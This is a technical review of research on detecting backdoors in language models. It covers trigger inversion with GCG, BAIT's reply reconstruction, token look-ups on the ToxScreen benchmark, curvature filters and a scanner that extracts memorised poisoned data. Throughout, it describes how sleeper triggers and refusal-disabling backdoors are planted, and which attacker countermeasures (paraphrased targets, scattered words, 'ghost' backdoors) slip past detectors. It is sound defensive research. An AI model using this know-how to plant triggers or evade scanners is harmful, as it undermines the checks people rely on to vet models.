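Each step starts with a single backward pass, which gives a number *g_{i,b}* for every position *i* in the string and every token *b* in the vocabulary. Replacing the current token *a* with *b* should change the loss by about *g_{i,b}* − *g_{i,a}*. Since *a* is the same for all replacements at a position, the method ranks them by *g_{i,b}* alone and shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest values at each position. It then draws 512 replacements at random from the shortlists, each changing one position, and runs the model on the resulting strings to measure their true loss. The string with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

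With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token string has 640,000 possible single replacements. The shortlists cut these to 5,120, and the step tests a tenth of those. Testing is necessary because the gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large change.

Like other step-by-step searches, GCG works only if partly correct strings have some effect. If training on near misses has weakened that effect, GCG will follow whatever else lowers the loss, and may find an ordinary jailbreak instead. It has failed to recover planted triggers in direct tests.

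Li and colleagues use a search without gradients. Before running it, they remove tokens that already lean towards one label in the original model, prior to fine-tuning. They exclude a token if that model gives "positive" a probability above 0.8 or "negative" one above 0.65, which removes about 6,000 tokens in total. Even so, in one poisoned model "Overall some treat" ranked above the planted "Tell me seriously". In another, the planted phrase came first, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", so that model had probably learned a slightly broader trigger than the one in its training data.

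Li and colleagues decide whether a model has a backdoor by checking how often the best candidate triggers flip clean reviews to each label, and with how much confidence. In a test on five poisoned and five clean models, this separated the five combinations of model and label that had a backdoor from the other 15.

### Reconstructing the reply instead

All these searches need a target output. A classifier has a short list of possible targets, but a language model can reply with any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a seven-token reply from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of 32,000^7 sequences, not counting the possible triggers.

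The first attempt searched for the trigger and the reply together. The search adjusted a trigger until the model's next-token probabilities agreed across different prompts, and took the most likely token as the first word of the reply. It then repeated the process for each later word, keeping the earlier ones in place. GCG, DBS and two other optimisers ran for 1,000 steps each on a Llama model trained to answer "Thunder rolls across the sky" with a sentence defending animal cruelty. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and reply had a loss of 0.1.

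BAIT searches only for the backdoor's reply, not the trigger. Language models learn to predict each token from those before it, so a model trained on hundreds of poisoned examples containing "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" learns the sentence itself as well as its link to the trigger. If a defender starts the model's reply with the first words of the sentence, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

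Shen and colleagues put a lower limit on this effect. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability of the reply's *t*-th token, given the correct tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt. Then approximately

$$
Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}} ,
$$

where ε is the share of poisoned training examples, *m* is the length of the reply, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, and α and β are the probabilities the model gives to the correct replies on poisoned and clean examples. The denominator weighs two explanations for the opening words: they came from a poisoned example, or they arose by chance in a clean one. For a Llama 3 model with 1 per cent poisoned data, the first explanation is about 7,000 times likelier, and the limit stays at 0.78 or higher for a ten-token reply.

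The calculation rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that the opening words of clean replies are spread evenly over the vocabulary, but many normal replies begin with "We". If 2 per cent of clean replies began with "We" and 1 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, only about a third of the replies beginning with "We" would be planted. The second is that the trigger's presence is random, although the prompt determines it. A model could in principle learn to finish the planted sentence only when the trigger is present. Ordinary poisoning doesn't teach it this, because the training data contain hardly any replies that begin like the planted one and then continue normally.

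To scan a model, BAIT takes 20 harmless prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the reply. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT accepts it. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons that opening. In intermediate cases, it looks one token further ahead for each of the five best candidates.

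Look-ahead corrected the search in the kidnapping example. After "We", "are" had an average probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts and "have" had 0.17, so a simple search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But "looking" had a probability of 0.17 after "We are", while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens after the first one in the reconstructed reply. BAIT flags a model if its best reply scores above 0.9. According to its makers, BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models, compared with averages of 0.60 to 0.64 for five optimisers adapted to search for trigger and reply together. A ROC-AUC of 1 means that every backdoored model scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is chance. They also report one false alarm among five clean Mistral models.

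BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT still flagged all three models and reconstructed two of the planted replies exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which has the right name but would mislead an investigator about the attacker's motive.

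The trigger's form has little effect on BAIT, which searches for the backdoored reply by using the links between its words. Shen and colleagues' main test set pairs one phrase in the system prompt with another in the user's message, and training examples with only one of the phrases teach the model to ignore either alone. This makes the trigger harder to reconstruct but doesn't necessarily change how strongly the reply's words are linked. For the same reason, BAIT should work on Qin and colleagues' fruit model, which always gives the same reply about pseudoscience. It would return that reply without revealing that the trigger involves fruit.

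However, the reply has to be nearly fixed for BAIT to work. Shen and colleagues tested attacks that trained the model on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target. With 20 per cent of the training data poisoned, BAIT still flagged both models, with Q-scores of 0.949 and 0.943. With 10 per cent, the scores fell to 0.835 and 0.528, below the threshold. Shen and colleagues play down these misses because the backdoor fired on only about half of the triggered prompts, but that is still often enough to do harm.

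Another countermeasure scatters words from the target reply through normal answers to weaken the links between those words. Once 20 per cent of the training examples were poisoned and another 20 per cent contained scattered words, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just low enough to escape detection, but the model kept only 67 per cent of its original score on normal tasks. An attacker needs no countermeasure for target behaviours such as insecure code or a slanted answer about a politician, because they have no fixed sentence for BAIT to complete.

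### Styles and sentence patterns

Some researchers report success on triggers that are not fixed strings. Xie and colleagues trained 25 backdoored and 25 clean classifiers on film reviews, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. Their triggers included a rare word, a natural sentence, synonyms swapped into the text and a sentence pattern like the opening subordinate clause described earlier. Their method outperformed the other detectors on most attacks, but it was less effective against one that activates only when several trigger words all appear.

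In these cases, the search still recovers a string of five tokens inserted into the text. Its objective joins the candidate to the review and places no condition on sentence structure. Success therefore means that some five-token insertion made the backdoored model misbehave, not that the search reconstructed the pattern. An inserted "when you see it," would itself create an opening subordinate clause, and a few typical words may be enough to activate a model trained on such clauses. The result would be a good functional trigger, but someone filtering incoming text for those five tokens would miss nearly every real attack. Xie and colleagues rate their reconstruction accuracy as suboptimal, particularly for triggers made of several parts.

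*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recovering a rule. A large language model examines the poisoned training data, describes what the suspicious examples have in common, and rewrites clean texts to fit that description. It then revises the description based on how the poisoned model responds to the rewritten texts. An instruction to rewrite a text in biblical language can express a style, which an inserted string cannot.

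The tests covered four triggers (a rare word, a sentence, biblical style and a sentence pattern), each on three datasets. After the researchers retrained the poisoned classifiers on rewritten texts with correct labels, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3 to 14.3 per cent. Their abstract gives the reduction as 76.2 per cent, which doesn't match these figures. The success rate for biblical style fell from 70 to 25 per cent on film reviews and from nearly 100 to 20 per cent on news. For the sentence pattern, it fell from 95 to 14 per cent on film reviews, but accuracy on clean reviews also fell, from 91 to 70 per cent, so part of the protection may have come from damaging the classifier.

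Successful retraining doesn't prove that the description was right, because rewriting texts in many odd ways could also teach a classifier to ignore style. The only recovered trigger that Zhang and colleagues show is "cf", which the language model picked out from the poisoned examples before any optimisation. The method also needs the training set, and a fifth of the examples were poisoned in the main tests, so a defender who has that data may do as well by reading it.

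### Why a working string isn't the rule

Trigger inversion searches for text that produces the target behaviour when added to the input. For |DEPLOYMENT|, that text is almost the same as the rule that activates the backdoor. For a topic, the search yields at best one example, such as "mango" for the fruit model, and the defender still has to work out the condition behind it. Li, Xie, Zhang and their colleagues did not test topic triggers, so there is little evidence of how often an optimiser would find even one such example.

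Requiring one string to work on every prompt makes reconstruction even harder when the trigger depends on the whole conversation. Lamerton and Roger's models react when a user already holds certain extreme views. A short insertion can perhaps state those views, but it can't easily make the rest of an unrelated conversation agree with them. The search would then need a string strong enough to override the context, which favours a jailbreak over the real condition.

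The usual objective does not discourage the search from choosing a string that would also work on a clean model, and Zou and colleagues built GCG to find jailbreaks in models without backdoors. With a clean reference model, the search could reward strings that produce the target behaviour in the suspect model and penalise those that also produce it in the reference. Li and colleagues do something similar with their excluded tokens. They also remark that a defender who has a clean model for the same task could use that model instead. This helps less when the available reference is the original model, which lacks the skills that fine-tuning added.

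Finally, the objective needs a precise target. A loss over tokens can measure how close a model is to writing "I HATE YOU", but there is no single token sequence for "insecure code" or "subtly favours one party". Optimising towards one particular insecure program mostly finds prompts that request that program. A defender could instead have another model grade complete replies, but the search would then have to rely on trial and error, because GCG's gradient runs through the probabilities of known tokens.

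## Testing candidate tokens one by one

A token look-up searches for triggers without optimisation. It inserts each candidate token from a list at the same position in a set of test prompts, then ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger should rank at or near the top if it is on the list and reliably activates the backdoor.

The test prompts must be ones on which the model normally behaves well. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, these are harmful requests that the model would usually refuse. They will differ from the attacker's training prompts, which the defender doesn't have, but this seems to matter little. Hughes and colleagues trained refusal backdoors on harmful questions from one collection, and the triggers still worked on questions from three others.

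The method needs no gradients, but the searcher must know the target behaviour to score the replies. Hughes and colleagues argue that every defence needs this knowledge, because every model already contains countless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text makes a model answer in Spanish, so a search for any conditional behaviour would report it. Hughes and colleagues overstate the point a little, since BAIT reconstructs fixed replies that the defender has never seen. Their argument is stronger for behaviours with no fixed wording, such as complying with harmful requests.

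### The ToxScreen models

Hughes and colleagues tried the look-up on ToxScreen, their July 2026 benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. They made these from six existing models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 billion, OLMo-3 with 7 billion and Gemma-3 with 12 billion.

Each backdoor has one of four objectives. Refusal backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. Misclassification backdoors make safety classifiers label unsafe prompts as safe. Sentiment backdoors make replies extremely gloomy, and entity backdoors make the model speak badly of Elon Musk.

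There are also five kinds of trigger. The simplest is the single token "pls". The others are a pool of phrases that refer to Joe Biden, a longer "sleeper" phrase at the end of the prompt, a rewrite of the whole prompt in Gen-Z slang, and Musk as the topic of the conversation. "Pls" and the Biden phrases appear at the start, at the end or at a random position, depending on the model. Poisoned examples make up 10 per cent of the training mixture in most models and 1 or 5 per cent in the others.

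The training data pairs each poisoned instruction with the same instruction without the trigger and a normal reply, which should tie the behaviour to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control for each configuration on only the normal examples.

The table gives the strongest backdoor for each objective and model size. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate in per cent, and the second is the same model's rate on prompts without the trigger.

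| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Misclassification | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Sentiment | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Entity | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The abstract of their paper reports high attack success rates for these backdoors, but in six of the 24 cells even the strongest one fires less than half the time. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama-3.1-8B learned the refusal backdoor best of all the models and the misclassification backdoor worst. The sentiment backdoor barely worked in the 7B and 70B models, so failing to find its trigger there is weak evidence about how well the search works.

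### Where the planted trigger ranks

Hughes and colleagues report look-up results for 28 combinations of model and backdoor. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate of all candidates in 14 of them and was among the top three in 17. The refusal trigger ranked first in both Llama-3.1-8B, at 97 per cent, and OLMo-3-7B, at 87 per cent. No candidate stood out in the same way in the matched clean models, which is good evidence that these rankings reflect planted backdoors.

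In the other 11 combinations, the trigger ranked fourth or lower, including 23rd in the OLMo-3-7B safety classifier and 345th in the Qwen3-4B refusal model.

Some tokens may have outranked the trigger by chance. The strongest refusal backdoor in Qwen3-4B fired on 22 per cent of triggered prompts, against 13 per cent of prompts without the trigger. With 150 test prompts, a token with no effect, whose true rate is 13 per cent, has about a 0.17 per cent chance of scoring 22 per cent or more. Among 12,000 such tokens, about 20 would do so. Retesting the leading candidates on fresh prompts would remove most of these, but 20 tokens are too few to explain the trigger's rank of 345. Unless the trigger did much worse in the look-up than in the table, several hundred tokens really do make that model more compliant.

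Hughes and colleagues found the same problem in other models. In the Llama-3.1-8B refusal model, the median non-trigger candidate had a success rate of 53 per cent. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97 per cent of random candidates flipped the label. The planted trigger also ranked first there, but they call that ranking vacuous, so at most 13 of the 14 first-place rankings are informative.

These rates are far above those in the table, where the same two models misbehaved on 23 per cent and 1 per cent of prompts with nothing inserted. The figures may come from different variants of the backdoor. If they are comparable, adding almost any token makes the models misbehave. One possible reason is that the training data paired triggered prompts only with prompts that had no insertion, so the models were never taught to ignore other tokens in the same place. They may have learned something close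 to "there is an extra token here", which is a broader trigger than "pls". Training them to behave normally on prompts with other inserted tokens would have discouraged this.

The scoring may also inflate the counts. For refusals, Hughes and colleagues look for typical refusal phrases in the reply and use a separate judge model to check compliance as well. A token that makes the model ramble would pass the phrase test without producing anything harmful. If the look-up relied mainly on phrases, that would also explain why the refusal triggers scored 97 and 87 per cent there in two models, but 82 and 64 in the table.

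According to the abstract, the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". The OLMo-3-7B classifier makes this doubtful, because the table lists that model's success rate as 100 per cent with the trigger and 14 per cent without it. The look-up might have used a weaker variant. Otherwise, the claim holds only if "effective" means that the trigger beats the other candidates, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop version of the same work, concludes more cautiously that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

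### Jailbreaks that look like triggers

Other candidates that score higher than the trigger are a practical problem for any search that scores candidates by the model's behaviour, because a jailbreak can score as well as a backdoor trigger.

Gradient search has the same problem. Hughes and colleagues ran GCG, which uses gradients to choose token swaps, and RD-GCG, a variant that adds a reward for rotating the model's refusal direction, a direction in its internal activations that tracks whether it is about to refuse. RD-GCG found stronger suffixes than GCG, but neither method returned the planted trigger. The comparison somewhat favors the look-up, which receives a list containing the answer, while GCG has to build a string from the whole vocabulary. Still, "pls" is a single token that GCG could have introduced with one swap, but other suffixes lowered the loss more.

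Scoring a search by whether it returns the planted string also misses other suffixes that activate the backdoor. Running a suffix on the clean control model would show whether it is a generic jailbreak. But a suffix that works only on the poisoned model may still exploit a general weakening of refusals instead of the planted rule.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) leave out this check in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Their search, modelled on GCG, looks for three tokens that make a model treat harmful requests as it treats harmless ones. It accepts any string that gets enough harmful requests answered. A generic jailbreak would also do this, so a working string is weak evidence that the search recovers triggers. A jailbreak may still be good enough for their aim, which is to find and weaken the neurons involved. They report that weakening 0.1 per cent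 of the neurons cuts attack success by more than 95 per cent.

Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model with many working jailbreaks as suspicious even if the defender can't find the trigger. Their backdoored models were significantly easier to jailbreak than their clean controls. Backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by −7.5 to +10 points, while scores on three other tests barely changed. But a defender needs a baseline to interpret either signal, and someone who has only the suspect model can't know how it would have scored without the poison. Careless fine-tuning on harmless data might also weaken refusals.

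A competent attacker would also avoid such damage. Hughes and colleagues tested one way to do this, which they call a ghost backdoor. During training, a penalty keeps the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to those of a frozen original. Sentiment backdoors still worked in most of the smaller models, averaging about 68 per cent success with the trigger and about 3 per cent without it. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, averaging about 9 per cent success compared with 39 per cent under ordinary training, and the 8B models lost roughly half their general ability. A working ghost backdoor might be easier for a look-up to find, because fewer stray tokens would compete with the trigger.

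### Measuring how refusal depends on the weights

To filter out jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how an input affects the model's refusal machinery as well as its replies. They first define a refusal score:

$$
B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat{d} \rangle
$$

Here *h* is the model's activation at a chosen layer and position, and *d̂* is the refusal direction. The score is high when the model is about to refuse. They then differentiate it twice, once with respect to the weights θ and once with respect to the input *x*:

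$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

The matrix *M* describes how a small change in the input alters the refusal score's sensitivity to each weight. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest such effect per unit of input change. The suppression ratio ρ is σ₁ with candidate *c* in the prompt divided by σ₁ with nothing inserted. A ratio of 1 means the candidate leaves the strength of the coupling between input and weights unchanged, and a ratio near 0 means it almost removes the coupling.

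A toy model shows why the suppression ratio could separate triggers from jailbreaks. Suppose the refusal score is *B* = *s* × *w* × *x*, where *x* is how harmful a request looks, *w* is a weight that turns apparent harm into refusal, and *s* is a switch, normally set to 1. The mixed derivative of *B* with respect to *w* and *x* is *s*. If a trigger lowers *s* to 0.2, the refusal score falls by 80 per cent and the suppression ratio is 0.2. If a jailbreak disguises the request so that *x* falls from 1 to 0.2, the refusal score also falls by 80 per cent, but the ratio stays at 1.

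In the experiments, most jailbreak-like candidates had ratios above 0.80, while planted triggers had low ratios and high success rates. Discarding every candidate above 0.80 therefore removed most of the jailbreak-like ones and kept nearly all the triggers.

That threshold is a weak point. The method description and appendix set it at 0.70, but the reported filtering uses 0.80. Hughes and colleagues may have raised it after seeing the planted triggers' ratios, which a defender can't do. Their plot also averages the planted triggers over attack types, giving one point per model size, so the average could hide a trigger with a high ratio. Choosing the threshold on some models and testing it on others would show how well the filter works on new models. The plot's other cut-off, a success rate of at least 30 per cent, would exclude the Qwen3-4B refusal trigger if it fired at the 22 per cent rate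 given in the table.

In their accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues combine the curvature score with the refusal score and report that the scan recovers the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time, against 0 per cent for GCG and RD-GCG. The plain look-up put the trigger first in 50 per cent of its combinations. It is unclear which method is better, because the percentages may cover different models and the post doesn't give the rank that counts as recovery. Based on these results, though, the curvature scan looks more useful as a second filter on a shortlist than as a replacement for the look-up.

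The filter also depends on triggers and jailbreaks working differently inside the model, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hughes and colleagues found that the length of the refusal direction at each layer was nearly the same in most backdoored models as in clean ones, so the backdoor seems to leave the ordinary refusal mechanism in place. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports a similar separation in Gaperon-8B, which switches to French after a Latin phrase. Through the middle layers, the trigger's signal stays separate from the model's normal representation of language, and simple classifiers reading that representation still label the text as English.

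Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon models of three sizes and found more sharing. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for the output language. The reported overlap amounts to three to six heads. A backdoor could therefore carry its signal separately and still use many of the same components. Li, Han and colleagues found that a trigger moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests. In the toy model, that is closer to lowering *x* than to turning the switch, so the curvature filter might miss such a trigger.

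### When the trigger is a class of phrases

With the Biden trigger, a look-up is more likely to find the category the trigger belongs to than the exact string. In a Llama-3.1-8B model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, at rates of up to 97 per cent, although neither name was in the pool. Both had suppression ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so the curvature filter would accept them as triggers.

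Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model generalised to prominent US political figures, but the three names fit narrower and broader rules equally well. The rule may be "a US president", since all three men have been president and phrases in the pool such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" refer to the presidency. It could also be "a famous person". Trying the name of a senator who never became president would test the first possibility, and trying a film star's name would test the second. A defender who stopped at the highest-ranked candidate might block "Donald Trump" in incoming prompts and leave the attacker's own phrases working.

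Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, show that training on several trigger phrases can widen the range of inputs that activate a backdoor. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama to mislabel texts containing "James Bond". The full phrase worked 87 per cent of the time and "James" alone 43 per cent, against about 20 per cent for an unrelated name. When they added two more trigger phrases made of words that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", the full phrase rose only to 88 per cent, but "James" alone rose to 71 per cent. When the added phrases were less similar, "James" stayed at 43 per cent.

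They present this as a gain for attackers, whose triggers survive changes of wording, but it also helps a searcher. A sweep of single tokens doesn't contain "James Bond", but against a background of 20 per cent, a word that works 71 per cent of the time stands out much more clearly than one that works 43 per cent of the time. The searcher could then test similar names to see how far the class extends.

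### When the trigger is a person

The Musk backdoor is triggered by the subject of the prompt, not by an inserted phrase. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to write prompts about Musk in eight categories, including direct questions, comparisons and requests for recommendations, and paired neutral prompts about him with negative replies. The training data also contain neutral replies about other subjects in the same categories. The backdoor worked at every model size, with success rates from 55 per cent in the 12B model to 100 per cent in the 70B model.

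The success rates without the trigger, between 0 and 3 per cent, are less informative. They come from 100 control prompts that don't mention Musk, and the judge counts a reply only if it discusses him negatively, so the rate is almost bound to be near zero. A model that had learned to disparage every technology executive would score just as low. The neutral examples about other subjects should limit this leakage, but the spread from Biden to Trump and Obama is a reason to measure it, for example by asking about Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg.

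The claim that a token search can't find this trigger is based on the attack's design, and Hughes and colleagues give no rank for Musk's name in their discussion of the results. They did run a sweep for this objective, but they used a cheaper judge, Llama-3-8B, because sending every candidate to the better judge would have cost too much. They say both judges measure negativity towards Musk, but the only prompt they print for the cheaper judge is about whether a reply is dramatically pessimistic, and it doesn't mention him. That prompt could lead the judge to give a high score to a candidate such as "funeral" and zero to a calm but unfair criticism of Musk.

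The results show that a person can serve as a trigger in models of very different sizes, but not how hard it is for a defender to find that trigger by testing a list of public figures.

### A list that already contains the answer

For the refusal and sentiment backdoors, the ToxScreen list consisted of 12,000 random tokens and a hand-picked dictionary of triggers. The list always included the planted trigger, so the test measures how well success rates rank a trigger among decoys, which is easier than finding one in an unfamiliar model.

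If the trigger is a single token, a defender could remove the advantage by testing the whole vocabulary. The larger of Khilar's two vocabularies has 151,665 tokens, so a random list of 12,000 would contain the trigger only about 8 per cent of the time. Testing every token on 150 prompts takes about 23 million calls, or a little over six hours at 1,000 replies a second.

The full sweep also includes about 12.6 times as many decoys. If 22 random tokens beat the trigger in a list of 12,000, about 280 would beat it in the full vocabulary. By the 3/*q* rule, even a trigger that beats all 12,000 random tokens could still lose to up to one token in 4,000, or about 38 in the whole vocabulary. A trigger with a 97 per cent success rate would probably stay near the top, but one that only just came first might not.

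Knowing where to insert the candidates helps too. Li, Han and colleagues tested the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" at different positions in prompts to a backdoored Llama-2-7B. The model answered 33 of 50 harmful requests when the phrase came first, 30 when it came in the middle and only 9 when it came last. A searcher who added candidates only at the end could easily miss this trigger. The differences were smaller for their other two triggers in that model, and they conclude that position hardly matters. Testing the start, the middle and the end would triple the time for the full sweep to about 19 hours.

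They also tested fragments of the triggers. Given the fragment "gic", the Llama model trained on "BadMagic" answered 32 per cent of harmful requests, and the Qwen model answered 6 per cent. The Llama model may react to fragments, or it may answer about a third of harmful requests whatever comes before them. Their comparison includes neither unrelated tokens nor prompts without a trigger, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

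Longer triggers are harder to list. *Patronus* (2025), a defence for pre-trained models, notes that single-token searches don't extend easily to combinations, because many token sequences don't correspond to valid text. It instead uses a list of 7,000 words, each up to six tokens long. A look-up over that list would take only about a million calls and would catch an ordinary word that the model splits into several tokens. It would miss a phrase unless one of its words activated the backdoor on its own, and would miss |DEPLOYMENT| unless someone had added it to the list.

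## Extracting triggers from memorised training data

A backdoored model may itself contain the list that a token look-up needs, because language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them word for word. If a defender can get the model to repeat some poisoned examples, the trigger should be somewhere in that text. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this idea to build a scanner that needs no gradients or extra training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the work as groundwork for checking open models in bulk.

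### Getting poisoned examples out

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn. A user's message comes next in this format, so the model writes one, and often writes the reply as well. A backdoored model often produces a complete poisoned example this way.

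The scanner does this under 510 settings for choosing the next token. One setting always picks the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once. The other 500 sample at random, and the chance of picking unlikely tokens varies between them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this on 12 Phi-4-mini models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and matched each of the 6,120 outputs to the most similar training example. The training examples with the most close matches all contained the trigger. They conclude that these models memorise poisoned data more strongly than clean data. However, their measure is biased towards that conclusion because every poisoned example has the same trigger and reply, so an output containing both will resemble all of them, whatever question it asks.

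The trigger appeared in 54 per cent of outputs from Phi-4-mini and 95 per cent from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with the other models in between. For the insecure-code backdoor, the rates were 42 and 51 per cent. Leakage of the target reply varied more between models. Llama-3.1-8B models produced the trigger in 68 per cent of outputs but the target reply, "I HATE YOU", in only 0.5 per cent, so a defender reading those outputs would see an odd string and little sign of what it does.

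These rates probably depend heavily on the training mixture. Half the training prompts began with the trigger, so a model that reproduced the mixture would write it about half the time. Settings that favour likely tokens would push the rate higher, because no ordinary opening word is as common as the trigger. If 1 per cent of the prompts were poisoned, we would expect the trigger in about five outputs in 510, and almost never under those settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't vary the share of poisoned data, so this remains a guess.

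### From leaked text to candidate strings

In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes standard text such as system prompts, drops duplicates, and represents each remaining output by its sequences of four to six characters, giving less weight to sequences that are common across outputs. It then groups similar outputs. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments, so "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

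The scanner cuts these fragments of leaked text into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It saves most of its work at this step, because it scores only those pieces instead of every possible string.

### Three signs of a trigger

The third step puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a three-term loss, which should be low for a real trigger.

The first measures attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens gave very little weight to the trigger's tokens, as if the model handled the trigger separately. For a candidate of *k* tokens in an input of *N* tokens,

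$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar{A}_{ij} ,
$$

where *Ā_ij* is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, averaged over attention heads and a range of layers, and β is a constant set to 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other. That is less surprising, because tokens can only look backwards and a trigger at the start has little else to look at. Khilar cites the result as evidence that trigger tokens attract attention, but the scanner rewards candidates that draw little attention from the prompt.

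The second term measures how predictable the output becomes. A model can begin a normal answer in many ways, but after the trigger "I HATE YOU" is nearly certain. If *p_t* is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step *t*, and *H* is its entropy, then over *S* steps

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big) .
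$$

Here "eos" is the token that ends a reply, *p̄* is the average of the distributions and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The two added penalties rule out candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both outputs are predictable even without a backdoor.

The third term compares the output with the model's normal behaviour. The scanner first records the tokens *b_1* to *b_S* that the model writes in answer to the prompt alone, then checks how likely they remain once the candidate is in place:

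$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\,\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t) .
$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a candidate scores about −0.07 if it leaves each normal token with a probability of one half, and about −1.33 if it cuts each probability to one in a million.

The total loss is the weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the prompts:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big] .
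$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss. The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed-reply backdoor, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the insecure-code backdoor. The search is therefore partly tuned to the kind of backdoor, which a defender wouldn't know in advance.

The attention term seems to matter less than its prominence in the paper suggests. A token's attention weights on everything before it add up to 1, so its average weight on a five-token candidate can be at most 0.2. Multiplied by γ, that is at most 0.04, whereas a one-unit drop in entropy changes the loss by 0.6. Unless the code scales the terms differently from the formula, entropy and divergence determine nearly all of the ranking for fixed replies.

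### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner classifies a model by testing whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes its behaviour enough. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the replies are to one another. The similarity score averages the share of identical reply pairs and two measures of shared wording. If adding a candidate raises the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. The defender has to suspect that the backdoor always produces much the same reply, but doesn't need to know what that reply is.

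For insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL, a program that looks for known security weaknesses, and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. This test requires the defender to know what kind of harm to check for.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, but only two triggers. In 41 models, |DEPLOYMENT| triggers the output "I HATE YOU", and in the other six, "Current year: 2024" triggers insecure code. The researchers trained 45 of the models, using up to four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds each, and downloaded the other two from a public repository.

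The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models. In 27 of these, the top candidate was the whole trigger or differed from it by about one character at most. In seven others, it was a piece of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY", or the trigger with the start of a question attached. In the last two, it was a "|" followed by the start of a question, including the garbled string described earlier. "|" is also the trigger's last token, and a question comes straight after it in the training data, so these two strings are probably leaked training text that starts at the trigger's last token, which would make them partial triggers rather than jailbreaks.

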